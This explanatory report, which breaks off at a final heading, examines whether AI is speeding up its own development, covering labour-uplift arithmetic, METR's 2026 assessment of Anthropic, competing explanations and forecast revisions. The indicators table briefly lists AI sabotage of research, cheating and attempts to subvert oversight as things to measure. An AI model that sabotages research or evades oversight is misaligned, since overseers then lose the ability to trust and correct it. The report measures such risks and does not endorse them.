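Even an exact figure for labour uplift would not show how fast models are improving, because researchers' labour is only one input. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asked how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of improvement.

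The calculation begins with methods. On a logarithmic scale, training compute and better methods make separate contributions to effective compute, and the two add up. Suppose that growth in training compute normally supplies 40% of progress and better methods supply the other 60%. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to provide the whole speed-up. Let m be the factor by which they improve faster than usual:

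0.4 + 0.6m = 2

m = (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7

Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

The next step is to turn faster methods into labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their labour won't double the rate at which they find improvements. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, in which each input has a weight:

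speed of methods = (labour)^a × (research compute)^(1 − a)

If the weights are equal, a is one half. With research compute on its usual path, the speed at which methods improve then rises with the square root of labour uplift. Making methods improve 2.7 times as fast takes about 7 times the labour (2.7 squared). Cotra's range of 2 to 3 corresponds to a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

The answer is sensitive to both assumptions. This table shows the labour uplift needed to double overall progress:

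| Training compute's share of normal progress | Speed of methods needed | Labour weight 0.55 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 times | 3.5 times | 4.0 times | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.4 times | 5.0 times | 5.9 times | 9.2 times |
| 40% | 2.7 times | 5.9 times | 7.1 times | 11.6 times |
| 50% | 3.0 times | 7.4 times | 9.0 times | 15.6 times |

The top left figure matches one that Kwa took from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and has no separate term for growth in training compute. So Kwa's 3.5 differs from the 7 in the worked example mainly because the two calculations count different inputs, and much less because they use different estimates of how useful AI is.

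Training compute's share depends on how fast methods normally improve. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 40% share implies that methods improve eightfold a year. Using the threefold figure from 80,000 Hours instead would raise compute's share to 56% and the labour needed to almost 11 times. Epoch AI's review of published estimates puts the improvement in pretraining methods "on the order of several times per year", which is too imprecise to settle which figure is right. The weight on labour is just as uncertain, because researchers still disagree about how much a shortage of research compute would slow a company with plenty of labour.

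Cotra's final estimate is higher than 4 to 9 because good ideas get harder to find. Normally, a company makes up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. When progress speeds up, the company uses up the easy improvements sooner, but its human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months is around 10 times, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

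This would be a great deal of help, more than hiring ten times as many people, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the speedup to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the 10 times she estimates a doubling of progress would require. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have overestimated their own gains before and Cotra's figure depends on the estimate that progress has doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same METR assessment to attribute a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. With the 40% share and equal weights, that would require about 4.7 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The low and high ends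 of METR's range would require about 2 times and 19 times the labour.

By the same formula, Kwa's labour uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.35 times as fast, and the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll would make it 1.6 times as fast. This is how Anthropic's staff could report a fourfold gain in output in the spring while the company said AI had not come close to doubling its progress.

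### Indicators of automation

With trials losing their volunteers and surveys measuring beliefs, it makes sense to look for signs of automation in how companies actually work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 indicators. Several of them concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control what AI does in the research process. An outsider's view of them today is patchy:

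| Indicator | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Good evidence for released models |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | A few results, such as METR's |
| Tests of whether a company's oversight would catch sabotage by AI | Only what the company or its evaluators publish |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | System cards and independent tests |
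| Fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Rough estimates |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Selected results |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Almost nothing |
| How researchers spend their time | Almost nothing |
| Defects in AI-produced work, with and without human review | Almost nothing |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Only incidents that companies disclose |
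| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Approximate headcount; little on performance |
| How a company divides its compute between uses | Rough estimates based on spending |
| Compute's share of research spending | Little without detailed accounts |
| What AI may do without human approval | Only policies that companies publish |

Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups start with headcount, which they can partly work out from LinkedIn, and with how companies divide their compute. Neither is easy to interpret. A company that has automated much of its research might need fewer people, or it might hire more, because people become more valuable while there are still important tasks only they can do.

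Outsiders can learn more from how a company divides its compute if they can separate the company's own use of its models from its customers' use. A growing company will need more compute for both, but if internal use grows much faster than customer use, the company is probably giving more of its work to AI. Spending figures alone are too coarse to show this reliably.

The companies hold most of the informative records. Time-tracking software could show whether researchers had stopped writing code and started checking it, and it would replace Kwa's guess about the share of time spent coding with a measurement. Some indicators are more useful in pairs. A company has more reason to worry if AI is taking part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work than if only one of these is happening.

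Companies would collect most of this data themselves and might understate their automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could run the staff surveys to a common standard, and that governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Common definitions would matter as much as honesty, since one company could count an hour as "coding" while another counts the same work as "reviewing AI output".

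Even a complete and honest set of indicators could give little warning of a sudden speed-up. Suppose AI did everything except choose the direction of research, and people still made those choices at their old pace. Most indicators would show heavy automation, but progress would hardly be faster. If AI then learned to make those choices too, the indicators would barely move, but progress could accelerate sharply. Repeated tests of AI's research judgement would warn of that change better than another count of lines of code, provided the company doesn't favour test cases where the human chose badly.

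## Testing whether progress has accelerated: the case of Anthropic in 2026

Most of the records that could show whether AI is speeding up its own development belong to AI companies. In August 2026, METR got access to many of Anthropic's. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason. The evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 is fairly good, but anyone outside the company has much weaker evidence about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

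### Eleven weeks inside the company

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, also lists separate metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts of a future model's results. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on the company's own measurements.

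Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result.

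Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on the question.

### What METR found

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its points are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. The AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate of the ratio of the new rate to the old as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

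The interval doesn't account for all of METR's choices in analysing the scores. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, Anthropic would have gained only about five extra weeks of progress in a year, which few people would have noticed.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the true acceleration smaller than 1.9. Other companies may instead tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

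METR based its overall judgement of "around twice" on more than the AECI. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa reports that most, though apparently not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't conflict with Naam's finding of much slower gains on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, so the newest scores, which determine the new slope, are probably the least precise.

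METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably influenced the earlier speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

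### What readers have to take on trust

METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Readers can check some findings much better than others:

| METR's finding | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The scores on METR's chart, but not the internal tests behind them |
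| The figure is 1.4 with all developers included | Public scores for released models |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | Only the part that rests on the AECI |
| Training compute didn't cause the acceleration | Outside estimates of total spending, which don't isolate training |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | Almost nothing, since Anthropic redacted the reasons |
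| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | Almost nothing, since Anthropic redacted the details |

Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. In one published interview quote, a researcher gives a "favored interpretation" of the acceleration that has nothing to do with AI. Anthropic redacted the interpretation itself, so readers can't judge whether METR was right to give it less weight.

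Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold details that might help competitors move faster. That is a good reason to hide how a compute multiplier works, but a weaker reason to hide the factor by which methods have sped up in each stage of training. A rival could learn from that factor how well Anthropic was doing, but very little about how to copy it.

Small differences between a company's private and public wording can be important. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version said "not yet" two, the level at which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic could fairly reply that it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

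### A jump with Mythos, or a faster pace

Anthropic's public models are consistent with a simpler explanation, that the company built a larger class of model and nothing else changed. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which were previously Anthropic's largest. Mythos Preview could therefore have been a one-off jump rather than a break in the trend.

In April this looked quite likely. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line. Estimates of a new slope were also very unstable with so few models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave a speed-up of 1.86 times if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if at Opus 4.6.

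Later models were a better test of whether the pace had changed. If progress had only jumped once, they would have stayed about six points above the old trend line. The internal models that METR saw were higher than that, and Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. A chart of public models would have missed this, because it always lags behind what the company has. For Mythos Preview the lag was at least six weeks, or more than three points at the new pace.

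Mixing public and internal models on one chart can exaggerate acceleration if they are dated differently. Suppose someone dated the early models by public release and the newest ones by the start of internal use, six weeks sooner. A year of progress would then appear to take 46 weeks, making the new pace look 13% faster and turning a true 1.7 into an apparent 1.9. Anyone who redraws the chart should check that every model follows the same dating rule.

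Several people redrew or reinterpreted METR's chart. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who had Claude Opus 5.5 make new versions of it agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the new pace starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, the figure is 1.69. On this reading, part of the 1.9 is a one-off gain from a bigger model, and only the rest should continue.

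The chart also looks different with only the Opus models, which have recently gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. Opus can't keep gaining faster for long, because it would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus has been catching up through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A reader who follows only Opus would therefore probably overestimate Anthropic's lasting pace. Following only public models would also have been misleading in April, because they didn't yet show the change.

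The jump account seems to conflict with METR's confidence that training compute hadn't started growing faster, because a much bigger model normally takes much more training compute. dprkay's explanation is that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the training compute of five or six models, even on a relative scale.

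### Reinforcement learning, arriving late

These charts can't show why the slope changed. The most interesting alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of posts that began in 2024 and discussed METR's assessment in November 2026. The pace of frontier AI progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models pulled ahead and became the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their pace of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

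nostalgebraist sees two companies that each sped up once, and no sign that the whole frontier doubled its pace in 2024 and then doubled it again, which would make it four times as fast as it was originally. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's need not be due to agents either, since it could come from the same large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

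The public scores give some support to the argument that Anthropic had been catching up with a faster trend that already existed. Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September both scored close to the straight line that Epoch AI had drawn through the best reasoning models since 2024. METR's lower figure of 1.4 also supports this argument, because a baseline that covers all developers already includes OpenAI's speed-up. Catching up would explain why Anthropic reached the industry's pace, but not why the pace then rose by a further 1.4 times.

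nostalgebraist's account also has to explain why METR's break came about eight months after Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The account holds only if Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to do this kind of training on a large scale. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about late 2025 than they seem to. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Under the usual assumptions about how labour and compute combine, that speed-up would make methods improve about 1.2 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. AI therefore probably couldn't have caused a doubling that began in October 2025, and METR doesn't argue that it did.

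Their real disagreement is about 2026. Cotra, who didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, takes it to mean that AI is probably the large majority of the reason Anthropic's models are *still* improving so fast. But OpenAI also kept up its faster pace after 2024, and AI could hardly have been responsible for that pace at first. So a sustained fast pace isn't enough to show that AI is causing it. METR may have had better evidence, but its reasons are redacted, so readers can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

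Data from individual stages of training could directly test whether reinforcement learning explains the faster progress. It comes after pretraining, so it can't explain faster progress in pretraining itself. METR saw metrics for both stages at Anthropic but published no separate figures for them.

OpenAI has published measurements of how well 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of text from its own codebase after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before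 the break and about 14% a year after it.

That is a striking change, but it doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was on the old ECI trend. The change might have come from OpenAI going back to scaling up pretraining after concentrating on reinforcement learning, or from choosing training data that looked more like its own code. The figures also come from OpenAI, not Anthropic. Still, they make it harder to argue that nothing important has changed since reasoning models arrived, and they show that a company can publish a measure like this without giving away its methods.

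### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

Even if AI did set off the acceleration, it may not have produced most of it directly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a gap in METR's conclusion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could also have spent more compute on experiments. Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with Ryan Greenblatt's weights:

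speed of methods = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes every researcher K times as productive. Researchers have more ideas ready to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable to the company. In this formula, that value depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If the price of compute stays constant, the company should keep buying it until the ratio returns to its original level, when the company will have K times as much compute as it started with.

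If K = 4, methods improve 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast with four times the labour and no extra compute. The extra compute multiplies that by 4^0.45, or 1.9, for a total of 4. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the change and compute 45%, whatever the value of K. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for research compute, which leaves 20% for other causes.

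Quotes from METR's interviews are consistent with this mechanism. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said the only bottlenecks now were ideas and compute, not code.

Tadepalli also tested the assumption, which is probably false, that compute has a constant price. To get more compute, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and customers, and either could get expensive. If the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, the company would buy less of it, and labour's share of the joint effect would rise from 55% to 80%. Labour's share would also reach 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds such slow adjustment hard to believe because the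 company must think about its compute constantly.

One objection is that progress from the extra compute can also count as "due to AI". In Tadepalli's story, Anthropic bought that compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI, it would have had neither the extra labour nor a reason to buy the extra chips. By that standard, METR's 80% can stand. But if a regulator capped research compute and left the AI in place, the speed of methods in the example would fall from 4 times to 2.1 times. Tadepalli's figure is therefore better for working out how to slow the acceleration, which is the use Tadepalli has in mind, while METR's is better for explaining what started it.

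A more serious problem is that Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before the acceleration. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. To explain an acceleration, research compute would have to rise above its usual path. A constant share of spending that grew at a constant rate wouldn't be enough, because the earlier pace already benefited from the same growth.

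On plausible assumptions, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, research compute would then also have to be 2.7 times its trend level. If total compute stayed on trend, Anthropic could achieve this only by giving research 2.7 times its previous share of compute, which is impossible if that share was already above 37%. Total spending may have grown faster than usual in the past year, but a long-run average of fourfold a year doesn't show whether it did.

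If research compute did rise that much, estimates of the labour uplift would be more consistent. Cotra thought that doubling Anthropic's progress might take a labour uplift of about ten, much more than the 2.5 that Thomas Kwa estimated from the company's code output. With research compute rising in step, an uplift of 2.7 would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli has shown that research compute could account for much of the acceleration, but whether it did depends on figures that Anthropic hasn't published.

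Data from OpenAI complicates both accounts. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) covers its researchers' use of agents, their code and their experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads its charts as showing that researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at OpenAI if AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

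The flat number of experiments is a problem for METR, because researchers with much more help should be testing more ideas. It is equally a problem for Tadepalli's model, in which companies buy compute to run those tests, but it doesn't refute either one. OpenAI's researchers may be running bigger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would not show. A rise in AI use since July has also had little time to affect finished models. dprkay guesses that new pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later stages of training.

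### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from repeating METR's study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the same baseline dates and analysis. If AI's help is the main cause, companies with similar models and similar internal use should speed up at around the same time. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's trend should have one break in 2024 and no second one in 2025 or 2026. The study should report results for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, since a single combined score can't distinguish these explanations. It should also count capability researchers, because two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a cause, and one considered it the biggest.

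Testing Tadepalli's argument requires a history of research compute since early 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A single snapshot can't show whether research's share rose after October 2025, but Anthropic could add figures for the earlier quarters. It could reveal less to competitors by setting the first quarter of 2024 to 100 and publishing the other figures relative to that. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations verify such figures, which matters more now that Anthropic has dropped METR's compute check.

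Finally, people on every side could write down what they expect from the next models. If the old pace was 15.5 AECI points a year, the accounts imply roughly these gains over six months:

| Account | Expected gain in six months |
|---|---|
| Mythos was a jump and the old pace has returned | 8 points |
| Mythos was a jump and the pace is now 1.63 times as fast | 13 points |
| The pace is now 1.9 times as fast and steady | 15 points |
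| AI's help keeps growing and the pace keeps rising | More than 15 points |

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual recent models are about five points wide, so six months of results could rule out a return to the old pace but could hardly distinguish a gain of 13 points from one of 15. Either AI or reinforcement learning could also cause a steady gain of 15 points, so predictions should cover the separate training stages too. Anthropic already makes such forecasts, as METR saw some for a future model. It could give several outside groups a sealed copy of its predictions before training begins and let them publish it alongside the results.

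## Turning measurements into forecasts and keeping score

A sealed prediction is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. Many predictions about AI fail this test because the forecaster never specified what would count or who would decide. A fixed procedure avoids most of the trouble:

1. Define the event and the deadline, and name who will judge whether it happened.
2. Write down a range, such as a median with a low and a high figure, and the chance of landing outside it.
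3. Extrapolate the trend from more than one past period and compare the results with the range.
4. Adjust for what the trend leaves out, using a model or judgement, and record the reason.
5. Set dates for reviewing the forecast, and note which results would change it.
6. Score the forecast at the deadline, even if it has become embarrassing.

Turning a measurement into a forecast that can be scored is harder than it looks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people estimated, among other things, the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its rating system that April, so those estimates could not be scored.

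A company reaches the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when it would sooner give up its human researchers than its AI ones. No company is likely to try this, so somebody will have to judge which it would give up. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* adds that public evidence about automation could arrive late if companies don't quickly release their most powerful models.

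The answers to even a well-defined question can be misreported. Readers found such an error in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a panel of AI experts. One question had asked panellists for a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people would judge, rather than their own probability. The institute corrected its report.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

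Ajeya Cotra came third among those 421 forecasters. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Over the 13 months from its release to the end of 2026, METR's various trends lead to very different places:

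| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Models since 2023, tasks from late January 2026 | 131 days | 40 hours |
| Models since 2024, tasks from late January 2026 | 89 days | 108 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 because recent models might be on a faster trend. Her range of 15 to 40 hours covers only doubling times between about 250 and 130 days. She gave a 20% chance to anything faster.

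In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why, by March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was noisy, but the model had reliably solved four of its tasks longer than eight hours, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then, if anyone could still measure it.

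Cotra also had a reason to expect the trend to steepen. Several people can divide up a month-long software project quite well, though they can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to one another, they might be able to keep making progress on projects of any length. She doubted that this would fully work, because somebody still has to understand the whole project, but the possibility made the upper end of her range hard to set.

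METR's November update estimated the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, a September model, at about a work week, which is already at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would reach roughly 80 hours, so her January forecast was too low and her March forecast may prove slightly too high. Her question was clearly defined, but before the deadline METR's old tasks became inadequate for measuring the best models. The new tasks differ from the old ones and most of their human completion times are estimates, so it is hard to score the forecasts more precisely.

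### What each method assumes

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same strength, and that the measured quantity will keep tracking the event of interest. A time horizon can keep doubling at the predicted rate without anyone knowing what horizon would let a company do without its programmers. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the forecaster still has to choose the period, and in Cotra's case that choice changed the answer from 18 hours to 108.

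A structured model replaces that single assumption with several smaller ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple example. It forecasts the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model assumes that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, grows exponentially once you subtract the 1 that stands for no help at all:

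months until AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AC arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median values in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. With those values, the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. If today's uplift were 1.2, near the top of what METR's second trial measured, the wait would be 33 months. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the wait would be 13 months. The model makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree, but it can't be used to determine how much AI is helping now.

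Asking a panel relies on its members' mistakes partly cancelling out, which works badly if they all read the same news or all underestimate the same trend. A median date also doesn't show whether most experts chose something close to it or split into camps on either side. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts.

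### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because AI could arrive many years late but only a few years early, which pulls the median past the peak. The group has since revised its forecasts several times:

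| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the previous one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's AC median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC medians are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland |
| November 2026 | Six authors expect SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down |

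The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December delay largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed part of that delay. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They did so partly because of new models and partly because METR changed its tasks, which is weaker evidence that AI progress had sped up.

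Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The change was a judgement, since extrapolating a trend can't show what horizon AC requires.

By August the group had added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon, and all three gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but they had chosen the inputs to all three themselves, and Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on the doubling time for uplift. Their ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

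The biggest change came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. From that assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. In August even Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on SAR before 2029. The new forecast drew on six methods:

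| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend labour uplift, as researchers report it, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of research uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
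| Use Tom Davidson's small model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it usually assumes AI already has better research taste, and because it lets automation keep raising the pace. The date moved later when the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The second method leaves out the extra speed that automation would bring, so it gives the latest date even though researchers may exaggerate their uplift.

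The six forecasts aren't independent, because the methods rely heavily on METR's assessment, Anthropic's data or both. One serious mistake at Anthropic would therefore affect much of the table. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't reach a strong conclusion about why the outcome had been so unlikely under their model. That leaves some doubt about the February date in particular, since it comes from the few runs that happened to match the outcome.

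They estimated a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors.

### Updating on a surprise

Suppose a rival to Kokotajlo's model had given a 40% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times. Call his model A and the rival B, round A's figure up to 4%, and imagine a reader who had thought A four times as likely as B to be right. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should multiply each side of those odds by the chance that each model gave to what happened:

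(4 × 0.04) : (1 × 0.40) = 0.16 : 0.40 = 1 : 2.5

A's probability falls from 80% to 29%. The event was ten times as likely under B as under A, which is enough to reverse a four-to-one preference for A. A may still be right, since events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

This calculation treats the speed-up as a fact. What readers actually saw was a report of one, from evaluators who had to interpret noisy data. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Under model A the chance of seeing the report is then 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1, or 13%. Under B it is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1, or 42%. The report is only 3.2 times as likely under B, and A stays slightly ahead. Other false-alarm rates give these results:

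| Chance of a report if the speed-up isn't real | How much more likely the report is under B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | 29% |
| 5% | 4.6 times | 46% |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 56% |
| 20% | 2.1 times | 66% |

A real speed-up is so unlikely under model A that even a small false-alarm rate has a large effect. If A is right and the rate is 10%, nearly three-quarters of reported speed-ups would be false.

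Nobody knows which row is right for METR's assessment. METR had much more evidence than a benchmark trend, which supports a low rate. But METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the 1.7 depends on two uncertain estimates, the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. If the overall figure were 1.3 and AI's share still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, which is much less unlikely under model A. The February 2027 date corresponds to the top row, because the filter discards every run that doesn't match the reported speed-up.

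### Scoring forecasts

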